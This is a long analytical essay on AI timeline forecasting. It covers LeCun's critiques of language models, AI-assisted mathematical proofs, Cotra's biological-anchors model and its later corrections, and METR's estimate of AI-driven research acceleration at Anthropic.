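Byrnes also compared the brain's algorithm to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had found despite a million-dollar prize but which might still turn out to be elegant. A system built on current methods later helped to prove the hypothesis, so perhaps such a system could find the brain's algorithm too. Byrnes considered this, and expected language models to be useful research tools, as existing software is, but not to make the discovery more or less by themselves. If they did, current methods would be enough to produce a system with the crucial ability, even though they lack it themselves.

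### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to pursue an alternative to language models. One of his best-known arguments against them concerns errors. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking an answer off course, and the model can't recover. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

(1 − e)^n

If e, the chance of an error at each token, is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct 37% of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens is correct about once in 20,000 attempts.

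LeCun's argument is weak where it assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake. Reasoning models often notice a mistake and go back. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis first ran to about 17 million lines. If each line had carried even a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal error, the whole proof would have had about one chance in 24 million of being correct. But Claude wrote it in Lean, a language in which software checks every step, so a mistake did not have to be fatal. LeCun's argument is stronger for work that has no comparable check.

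*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the reliability of 18 models on very easy questions, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The average fell to 85.8% when models got credit only for answering consistently across repeated tries and variants, but the same five models scored 100% when one success out of several tries was enough.

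Most of these failures therefore come from using an ability inconsistently rather than lacking it, which suggests a difference of degree. The exam also understates how well models do on ordinary easy questions, because its designers kept only starting questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong.

LeCun's other main argument is that text contains too little information about the physical world. He wants networks that learn to predict what will happen next from video and similar data. They would predict abstract features and ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of every leaf on a tree. A system could then plan by predicting the results of its own actions.

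The exam gives this argument some support. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found consistent weaknesses on 2,876 image questions that people find easy, including counting objects and following them as they move. Current models also train on images, so a lack of pictures can't be the whole explanation.

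But *HumanSightBench* doesn't establish why models fail, and neither result shows that the kind of network LeCun proposes would do better. Developers may have put less effort into perception than into mathematics and programming. Longer reasoning has helped less with perception than with any other gap people can measure today, so perception is the best place to look for a limit of current methods.

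### What the mathematics of 2026 shows

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. Paul Erdős had proposed in 1946 that, among n points in a plane, the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n. Mathematicians had worked on the problem for 80 years, so the model couldn't have found the answer in its training data.

The Riemann hypothesis was a harder test that people had named in advance. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes UCLA mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March that mathematicians value such problems partly because they expect a solution to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Alpöge and Claude had a proof eight months after his remark.

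Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reproduces Alpöge's account of how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two quite different approaches that already worked together in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. He says Claude then far outpaced him and made dozens of suggestions that amazed him. The work took about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), and Alpöge admits he doesn't yet understand all the arguments.

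Mathematicians are still working out how original the ideas are. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford said that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, used many ideas that people had toyed with but never managed to put together. The proof of the full hypothesis struck him at first glance as quite different. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard, also at Oxford, called it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI and noted that no human fully understands it yet.

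These results refute the claim that current methods can only repeat or lightly rearrange what people have already written. They also weaken any argument that assumes poor sample efficiency must prevent original work, because Claude did this work without whatever abilities it lacks. By the *Hindustan Times*' count, AI has helped to solve hundreds of long-standing problems since September, so developers haven't just picked a few that suited their models.

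Mathematics is unusually well suited to reinforcement learning, though, because a proof checker can easily verify as many of a model's proofs as training requires. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to work for anything that people can definitely test, including the improvement of AI itself. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that the ability won't extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

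The relevance of these proofs to transformative AI depends on how much of the work needed for it resembles proving a theorem. Designing a more efficient training recipe does to some extent, because an engineer can run it and measure the error. Running a laboratory or a company mostly doesn't, because feedback comes late and people disagree about what it means. In terms of the three grades of generality, the proofs show that training can find remarkable abilities on a real budget in one large area. They are much weaker evidence about areas where nobody can supply millions of checkable exercises.

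Uneven performance is also a poor guide to what will remain difficult. In July, the blogger Alberto asked in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* how a model that could refute an Erdős conjecture scored only 7.8% on games that ordinary people find easy. Those games looked like solid evidence of a missing ability, but by September the next model had a nearly perfect score on them.

### What researchers believed

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for a report it published in March 2025. About 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

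This result shows that doubts about scaling were common among specialists, not just a few famous critics. But it predates 2026, including the near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3. Also, the question was about scaling up, and hardly anyone expects developers to enlarge today's models without improving them, so a researcher who expected ten more years of ordinary improvements could have given the same answer as Sutton or LeCun.

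## How the rate of progress moves a forecast

If current methods can reach transformative AI with some finite amount of compute, a forecaster can estimate the date by division. Let G be the number of orders of magnitude between the largest training run of a base year and the requirement, counted in FLOP at that year's efficiency. If training compute grows by a factor c each year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor a, the gap closes after

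G / (log c + log a) years,

with logarithms to base ten. Suppose the requirement with 2020 methods is 3 × 10^35 FLOP, twelve orders of magnitude above GPT-3. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, it gains 0.56 orders of magnitude annually and closes the gap in about 22 years, in 2042. At 10.7-fold a year it gains 1.03, which takes about 12 years and gives 2032. Astral Codex Ten uses 3.6 for the growth that Cotra expected and 10.7 for what Epoch AI later measured.

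Epoch AI's figure for the growth of training compute alone is also 3.6. The table holds compute growth at that rate and varies only the algorithmic factor, using values from the studies discussed earlier.

| Yearly algorithmic factor | Years to gain 12 orders of magnitude | Date, starting in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no progress) | 22 | 2042 |
| 1.6 | 16 | 2036 |
| 2.2 | 13 | 2033 |
| 3 | 12 | 2032 |
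| 6 | 9 | 2029 |
| 10 | 8 | 2028 |

Raising the assumed rate of progress from none to 1.6-fold a year shifts the forecast date by about six years, while raising it from sixfold to tenfold shifts it by little more than one. So the disagreement among the higher estimates matters less for the date than it seems to.

Each order of magnitude added to the compute requirement delays the forecast by about one year at the faster rate of growth and nearly two at the slower rate. Cotra's short-horizon and long-horizon anchors are at least five orders apart, so the choice between them shifts the forecast by at least about 5 years at the faster rate and 9 at the slower one. Astral Codex Ten, by contrast, suggests that her choice of horizon makes little difference across a gap of twelve orders of magnitude.

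The formula treats c and a as separate, but researchers need compute to test new algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) therefore uses a standard economic model of research,

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ,

where A is the quality of the algorithms, E is the compute spent on experiments, β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. For A to grow at a steady rate, that rate has to be λ/β times the growth rate of E. If experimental compute grows half as fast, algorithms eventually improve half as fast too. In the 12-year example, halving the growth of compute alone would stretch the wait to 16 years, but halving both would stretch it to 23. The model assumes that compute limits research more than the number of researchers does.

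### Why Cotra's median was later

Cotra's full model gave a median of 2052, ten years later than steady growth of 3.6-fold a year would imply, mainly because growth slows in her model. As Epoch AI summarizes her assumptions, spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025 until it reaches 1% of the largest country's GDP. The price of compute halves every two and a half years and levels off after falling by six orders of magnitude. Algorithmic progress can also reduce the compute requirement only up to a cap, which differs between anchors. Cotra reasoned that there was less room to reduce a requirement that was already low, as the lifetime anchor implies.

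A simplified calculation shows how much the caps matter. It starts with the requirement of 3 × 10^35 FLOP and assumes that algorithmic progress halves it every two and a half years, until it has fallen by a factor of 1,000.

1. Cotra expected a training run costing $1 billion by 2025. At her prices this would buy about 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Algorithms would be four times as efficient as in 2020, so effective compute would be 1.6 × 10^27, which leaves a gap of 8.3 orders of magnitude.
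2. From 2025 the three trends together multiply effective compute by about 2.5 a year.
3. In about 2042 spending reaches 1% of US GDP, or roughly $400 billion, and can then grow only as fast as the economy. Growth in effective compute falls to about 1.8-fold a year.
4. In 2045 algorithmic savings reach their cap, and growth falls to about 1.4-fold. The gap closes in about 2051.

Without the caps, the same trends would close the gap in 2046. The close match with 2052 is partly luck, because Cotra's median comes from a wide distribution of requirements. She also gave a 10% chance that none of the anchors is high enough, so her model reaches 50% overall only when the probability assuming one of them is high enough reaches 56%.

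The caps also help explain a result from a 2022 forecasting tournament. The organizers asked 169 people, including 80 "superforecasters" with strong records on other questions, about several quantities that correspond to Cotra's inputs. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) put the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's model and got a median date of about 2090, even though the superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did.

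| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Time for algorithms to halve the compute required | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Time for spending on the largest run to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |

If algorithms can cut the compute requirement by at most a factor of 1,000, halving it every 1.6 years reaches that limit by about 2036. After that, the date depends on spending and prices, which together raise compute by only about 29% a year on the superforecasters' figures, so the simplified calculation gives 2089. Hadshar also tried lengthening the superforecasters' algorithmic halving time to 2.7 years, and the model's results hardly changed.

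The tournament is weak evidence for 2090. By 2023, the cost of the largest training run had already passed the superforecasters' figure for 2024, and compute was cheaper than they had expected. They also probably wouldn't have accepted Cotra's model, since they gave transformative AI, defined as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%, a 3.75% chance by 2070, while the model gave about 35% with their inputs.

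### How the forecast fared

Cotra said that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She started from Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time for image recognition and lengthened it to two to three years. In a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, she argued that image recognition is a narrow problem with a clear score that many researchers can work to improve. Researchers couldn't work on transformative AI directly because it didn't exist yet, so progress would have to come through substitutes such as better image classifiers. Building it might also require separate advances in vision, language and movement. She acknowledged "massive room for judgment" about the size of the adjustment.

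In his February 2026 retrospective, Scott Alexander concluded that this was Cotra's largest error. He drew on John Crox's 2025 review of a later model by Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Davidson kept Cotra's way of estimating the requirement but added the effect of AI on research. Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, whereas Epoch AI measured 200%, a tripling each year. He reports that Davidson's model originally gave a date of 2043 and gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers.

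In Davidson's model, Crox started with effective compute growing about 2.5-fold a year and raised this to about 12-fold. Effective compute would grow by twelve orders of magnitude in 30 years at the first rate and in 11 at the second. Physical compute contributed about as much to the difference as algorithms did, because Davidson's settings implied roughly twofold annual growth in physical compute, while Epoch AI's data showed four- to fivefold.

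The faster rates alone moved full automation of the economy from about 2040 to late 2034. Crox then cut the requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, measured with 2022 algorithms, because he judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. With both changes, the model gave late 2028. He settled on about 2030 after allowing for slower growth and considering a range of scenarios. So a large part of the correction depends on his judgment of what AI could do in 2024, which has little to do with the rate of progress.

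Cotra had already moved her median to 2040 in August 2022, before most of this evidence existed. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, thought that training with short horizons might be enough, and had seen faster progress than she expected. A reader of Alexander's retrospective pointed out that none of these changes was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress, and inferred that several other inputs to the original model could have produced an earlier date. The reader suspected that social pressure had kept the first forecast respectable. Alexander replied that Cotra had used the only suitable study available.

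Cotra's forecasts for 2026 were also too cautious. In January she predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a person 24 hours, up from about five hours at the time. METR estimated about 12 hours for a model released in February, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66. In March she raised her end-of-year guess to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Her January forecast used a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, based on the trend since 2019, but the length of these tasks had doubled every three and a half months during 2025. The 2025 rate would have given 54 hours. She also put the chance that AI would fully automate AI research in 2026 at 10%.

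The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo also moved his median forecast earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. He is forecasting when AI will be good enough that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it.

### Whether the correction is fair

Cotra lengthened the 16-month halving time from the study she used. On a logarithmic scale, this adjustment explains about 30% of the difference between her rate of progress and threefold a year. The rest comes from the study's own estimate, and Alexander attributes this part of the difference to the study's easy target, AlexNet's accuracy.

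But the threefold rate comes from language models predicting text, which is also a well-defined task with a clear score, so Cotra's reason for expecting slower progress on transformative AI applies to this rate too. Someone could accept that language models became three times as efficient each year and still think that the compute required for the abilities needed to run a company fell much more slowly.

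*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three similar estimates for language models, with halving times of 6 to 8 months. But none of them measures how fast the compute required for transformative AI fell.

Adding the threefold rate to Cotra's model may also count some progress twice. Her requirement assumed 2020 methods, which already included the transformer. The threefold rate comes from models released between 2012 and 2023, and in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, most of the gain over that period came from adopting the transformer. Cotra also assumed that developers would have all the data they needed, so her baseline may already include at least some later gains from better data.

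Gundlach's figures of 1.6-fold and 2.2-fold a year are a more cautious choice, since they measure progress since GPT-2. With compute growing 3.6-fold a year, they give dates of 2036 and 2033 in the example above, much closer to 2032 than to Cotra's median. Her rate of 1.3-fold to 1.4-fold a year was lower than all the central estimates in the earlier comparison, so correcting it upward is right, though the size of the correction is less certain. The correction is also not evidence about whether 3 × 10^35 FLOP would be enough.

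The corrected date also hasn't passed, so Alexander judged Cotra's model nearly right by comparing it with what forecasters believe now. They could all be wrong in the same way, particularly if current methods lack something that no efficiency gain can provide.

### A forecast with two branches

Cotra assumed that if none of her anchors was high enough, nobody would build transformative AI this century. A forecaster can replace that assumption with a second branch. Let p be the probability that current methods, with continuing improvements, will suffice. Let A(t) be the chance that they succeed within t years if they do suffice, and B(t) the chance that somebody finds and develops a new paradigm within t years if they don't. The overall probability is then

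F(t) = p × A(t) + (1 − p) × B(t)

For example, suppose the remaining gap in the first branch is equally likely to be anything from zero to twelve orders of magnitude. Suppose also that in the second branch there is a 4% chance each year that a new paradigm produces transformative AI. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, it covers 5.6 orders of magnitude in ten years, so A(10) is 46%. At 10.7-fold a year it covers 10.3 orders, and A(10) is 86%. B(10) is 1 − 0.96^10, or 34%, at either rate.

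| Chance that current methods suffice | Within 10 years, at 3.6-fold growth | Within 10 years, at 10.7-fold growth | Median wait, at 3.6-fold growth | Median wait, at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 46% | 86% | 11 years | 6 years |
| 60% | 41% | 65% | 12 years | 8 years |
| 20% | 36% | 44% | 15 years | 12 years |
| 0% | 34% | 34% | 17 years | 17 years |

Faster growth raises the ten-year probability by 24 percentage points for someone who thinks current methods will probably suffice, but by 8 points for someone who gives them a 20% chance of sufficing. So two people can accept the same measurements from Epoch AI and change their forecasts by different amounts.

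Faster growth also makes a failure to reach transformative AI more informative. Suppose p is 60% and six years pass without transformative AI. At 10.7-fold growth, developers would have covered half the possible gap, and p should fall to about 48%. At 3.6-fold growth, they would have covered much less of it, and p should fall only to 58%.

The branches aren't completely independent, because cheaper training lets more people test unusual ideas and capable AI systems may help find a new paradigm. But both effects depend on research, and there is no reason to expect a tenfold efficiency gain in today's models to bring a new paradigm closer by any particular number of years.

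The second branch would have mattered even in Cotra's model. Giving her 10% of hopeless cases a 4% chance of success each year from 2020 would have raised her probability for 2050 by about 7 percentage points, from 47% to 54%. Yudkowsky had made a similar argument: if the old paradigm was going to take until the 2050s, he expected people to find a new one long before then. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander calls this a sound argument for a date earlier than Cotra's, although he thinks that so far it is the old paradigm that has produced results early.

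### How soon a new paradigm might arrive

In May 2026, Alexander argued in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that needing a breakthrough isn't a good reason to expect a long wait. He used Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something which has lasted a given time will probably last about as long again. The transformer was nine years old, so the median wait for an advance of similar importance should be nine more years. Modern deep learning dates from about 2010, which gives 16 years for an advance on that scale.

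He also gave a 25% chance of such advances within three and five years. These figures follow from the usual mathematical version of the rule. If s years have passed since the last advance, the chance of waiting at least another t years is

s / (s + t)

This equals 75% when t = s/3, which is 3 years for the transformer and a little over 5 for deep learning. Many forecasters who think language models will suffice expect transformative AI on about the same timescale.

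The same formula also gives a 25% chance that the wait will exceed 3s, which is 27 years for the transformer and 48 for deep learning. Alexander mentions that the distribution has a heavy tail but uses only the short waits in his argument. The argument is a reason not to be sure that a new paradigm is far away, but it doesn't justify confidence that one is near.

The answer also depends on which past advance the forecast counts from. Alexander's list of landmarks includes reasoning models in 2024 and the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network, in 1967, which would give medians of 2 and 59 years. He chose the transformer and deep learning because critics such as LeCun say the field went wrong at about that level. But the size of the last advance doesn't determine the size of the missing one, and the next major advance might not supply the missing ability. If transformative AI needs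 two new ideas, his 25% applies only to the first.

Against the objection that new ideas get harder to find, Alexander argued that fields usually attract more researchers as they grow, which keeps the time between advances roughly constant, and that AI research has grown unusually fast. He therefore regards Lindy's law as an upper bound on the wait. That seems too strong, since researchers have been looking for better learning algorithms throughout the nine years, and the length of a search depends on more than the number of people looking.

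He also expects little delay between discovery and use. He thinks companies spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, and the data centres now exist. A short delay is plausible for a method that runs well on the same chips and learns from similar data. A method that learns continuously from its own experience might need different training environments and software, and developers would still have to learn how to tune it.

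Another part of Alexander's argument fits poorly with Lindy's law. He thinks leading companies won't risk pursuing new paradigms while language models still improve with scale. If scaling stops working, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try proposals they already have, and then progress will resume from where it stopped. But if companies mostly ignore alternatives until then, the years before that point shouldn't count for much in estimating how soon they will find one. His expectation of a short delay also assumes that one of the existing proposals works. No theory of the cortex, for example, has yet led to an algorithm that can do what the cortex does.

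In the two-branch example, Alexander's nine-year figure raises B(10) from 34% to 53%, and the 16-year figure raises it to 38%. Either is a reasonable rough starting point for someone with no view about what is missing. Byrnes, who has such a view, guesses in *Foom & Doom 1* that AGI is probably 5 to 25 years away, but adds that nobody really knows.

### Whether it would arrive abruptly

Alexander and Byrnes disagree more sharply about what would happen next. Alexander expects a new paradigm to continue the existing trend. Byrnes expects it to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent with perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research, counted from when it first does something impressive. Thirty person-years is about five weeks of work for 300 people. Byrnes contrasts this with the scenario *AI 2027*, in which the same progress takes millions of person-years.

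Byrnes's estimate follows from his belief that the brain runs a fairly simple, general learning algorithm. He thinks, for example, that controlling each new kind of robot won't require new research, whereas economists expect people to do that research and many AI forecasters expect future AI systems to do it. His reason is that a person given the controls of an unfamiliar robot gets better at using it within a few hours. Once an algorithm can learn like that, most of the work developers now do to add one skill after another becomes unnecessary.

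He also expects such a system to need very little compute, so the size of the largest training runs would not indicate that it was close. Measured against today's methods, efficiency could appear to improve by ten orders of magnitude in a few months, which would take about a decade at the recent rate. A forecaster who tracked only effective compute would see nothing unusual until that happened.

The history of machine learning gives limited support for the idea that a new algorithm would suddenly make AI far more capable. The transformer had a large advantage over earlier networks, but turning it into ChatGPT took years of tuning, new training methods and much bigger budgets. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with enormous potential profits. A new algorithm would probably also be inefficient at first. Until engineers adapted it to particular chips, it might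 be slow, expensive and only moderately capable, which would give other people time to notice it.

Byrnes can reply that the transformer is the wrong comparison because, in his view, it lacks the ability that would make further development quick. Past cases can't easily settle the disagreement, since nobody has yet built the kind of system he has in mind. His estimate of 30 person-years is no better supported than the claim that intelligence has a simple core, and the brain doesn't show how much work people would need to perfect an artificial version.

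In the two-branch forecast, how abruptly progress comes affects the warning time more than the date. In the first branch, a forecaster can track growth in effective compute and revise the estimate of the remaining gap as models improve. If Byrnes is right about the second branch, B(t) could stay at a few percent a year until shortly before a new method works, and a forecaster could learn almost nothing about when that will be from the falling training costs of language models.

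## What the progress depends on and whether it is speeding up

The speed of algorithmic progress depends on researchers' resources, although forecasters often treat it as a steady trend, like the falling price of chips. Progress requires people to come up with ideas and write the code to test them, and computers to run the tests. Some improvements also save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones, so companies get the full benefit of these only as their budgets grow.

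All of these inputs grew quickly during the years the public estimates cover, so the rate of threefold a year comes from a period when companies kept hiring people, buying chips and training larger models. The rate could fall if that growth stopped. It could also rise if AI systems took over part of the researchers' work, since a company can run many copies of a model without hiring anyone.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, relates labour and compute with a simple formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

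rate of software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

L is research labour, human or AI, and C is the compute available for experiments. Because the exponents add to one, doubling both inputs doubles the rate of progress. Doubling labour alone raises it by only about 46%, since twice as many researchers share the same chips. To double the rate without more compute, a company would need about 3.5 times as much labour. METR (2026) made the same guess in a July note.

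A company's researchers could be three times as productive while its research is only about 1.8 times as fast. Many claims about AI's effect on research concern researchers' productivity, the larger number.

### Whether scarce compute would hold back AI researchers

If AI systems could do everything human researchers do, labour would become almost free while experimental compute stayed the same. Under Greenblatt's formula, a hundred times as much labour would make progress about 13 times as fast, and adding more would always speed it up further. Sceptics expect the speed-up to reach a ceiling early, because even a brilliant researcher has to wait for experiments to finish.

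Economists express this disagreement with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Let L and C be multiples of today's labour and compute, and assume that the two matter equally at present. The general formula is then

speed = (½ L^ρ + ½ C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is 1, this becomes L^0.5 × C^0.5, which is close to Greenblatt's version. The table shows how much faster research would go with more labour and no extra compute.

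| Elasticity σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2.6 | 4.6 | 36 | no limit |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ at about 2.6, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over those years, and the estimate is based on how the companies responded. If companies shift heavily from people to compute when compute becomes relatively cheaper, the two are good substitutes.

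They then assumed that useful experiments have to be close in size to the largest models. These experiments became more expensive because the largest models grew faster than chip prices fell. With that assumption, the estimate dropped to about zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra compute.

Data from the same companies and years therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on how large an experiment has to be. Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's growing advantage with very small models, which suggests that small experiments can reveal improvements that matter at scale. The conflicting results on the Muon optimizer suggest that small experiments can also mislead. Neither estimate is strong evidence, because the data cover only four companies, and those companies were expanding because investors gave them money, not just because relative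 prices changed.

AI researchers might also use their compute better. They could catch bugs before starting a large run, stop hopeless experiments early, and choose better experiments. Each efficiency gain would also reduce the compute needed to repeat an experiment at a given level of capability. But human researchers already have strong reasons to save compute in these ways, and as models improve, researchers want to run experiments on more capable ones.

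Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and notes that having less compute makes it harder to run experiments. But smaller companies can copy the leaders' methods and train on the outputs of the leaders' models, so their own models don't show how much they could have discovered for themselves.

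### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence of a recent speed-up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews.

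METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's general capability index. It found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

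That baseline starts at about the time of the 2024 acceleration that Epoch AI linked to reasoning models, so METR probably wasn't just measuring the arrival of those models again.

METR's figure of 1.9 relies partly on models that Anthropic hadn't released. Anthropic had reported 1.7 when it released Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi says he thinks the unreleased models rule out the possibility that progress jumped once, with the model Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate, though the public models alone could still fit that pattern.

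Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices in the analysis gave METR figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier results may have understated what its models could do, or Anthropic may tune its models to popular tests less than other companies do.

METR also lists reasons its conclusion might be wrong in either direction. The index concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' practical impact.

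Outsiders can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish defended the decision, arguing that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. METR therefore wasn't simply repeating the company's account, but the public has to trust its judgment.

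The index rises roughly with the logarithm of effective compute, so doubling its rate of growth means squaring the factor by which effective compute grows each year. Suppose effective compute had been growing 10.7-fold a year, the product of 3.6-fold growth in training compute and 3.0-fold growth in efficiency. For the index to rise 1.9 times as fast, effective compute would have to grow about 90-fold a year. If training compute still grew 3.6-fold, efficiency would have to improve about 25-fold a year.

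These rates are for the whole industry, not Anthropic alone, but they show how much efficiency would have to improve under a literal reading. Even METR's lower figure of 1.4 would require a nearly eightfold improvement a year. A 25-fold rate is far above the central estimates of frontier progress from earlier years. Part of the acceleration probably came from training aimed at the kinds of tasks in the index, which would reduce the compute needed for other abilities much less.

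### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but was very unsure of this. It thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mostly helps people with their research and rarely makes fully independent contributions, although there were signs that independent contributions would soon matter more.

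Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. He argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments as well. Under Greenblatt's formula, research could double in speed with 3.5 times the labour and the same compute, or with twice as much of each. In the second case, labour accounts for 55% of the speedup on a logarithmic scale. If unrelated causes account for a fifth of the acceleration, the share due to AI labour falls to 44%.

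The two estimates partly measure different things. If Anthropic bought more experimental compute because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test, AI was one cause of the purchase. But the distinction between AI labour and compute matters for predicting what would happen if chips became scarcer. On Tadepalli's account, AI labour alone would not have produced most of the acceleration.

Anthropic employees give much higher figures. In informal polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. If all research labour had become 12 times as productive, research would be almost four times as fast by Greenblatt's formula, even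 without extra compute, which is above METR's range.

METR called the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort, and because a person who finishes one kind of task much faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. In an earlier review of an Anthropic staff survey, METR (2026) also criticized the survey's sample size and question framing.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter test for an earlier claim of fourfold productivity. The claim passes if Anthropic would be equally happy to lose all AI assistance but have every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considered it very unlikely that Anthropic would be. By this test, someone who uses AI to write ten extra programs of little value hasn't become ten times as productive.

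Experiments can avoid relying on people's impressions. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active work to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

Both groups had AI help, so the result measures only the difference between two models, and the speed-up over working without AI may be larger. But the experiment covered only one task, with an easily measured goal, and random assignment doesn't make that task representative. Deciding which training method to try next is a different kind of work, and testing the choice may take weeks of computing.

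### OpenAI's use of AI agents

In September 2026, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. This ratio measures how much AI the company uses, and a large increase in agent work could have a small effect on progress if agents do tasks that researchers previously considered too unimportant to do.

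The work that people still do also limits how much the whole process can speed up. If agents did half of a project instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the project would take half as long. Better agents couldn't shorten it further unless they took over more of the work. People also need time to check the agents' work and fix failures.

OpenAI says it is making strong progress toward building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express. Even an automated researcher might not speed up AI progress. If new ideas get harder to find, a company may need more and more help from AI just to keep progress steady. AI could then be responsible for much of the progress without making it faster.

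METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers is a reason not to treat Anthropic's doubling as the new rate for the whole industry.

### Faster progress without faster growth in compute

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, credits algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in capabilities. He discloses that most Claude models released in 2026 took under 10^26 FLOP to train. This supports his claim, especially since some of those models advanced the frontier. METR likewise ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration. Yet Gundlach and colleagues found that most past efficiency gains appeared only because training runs kept growing.

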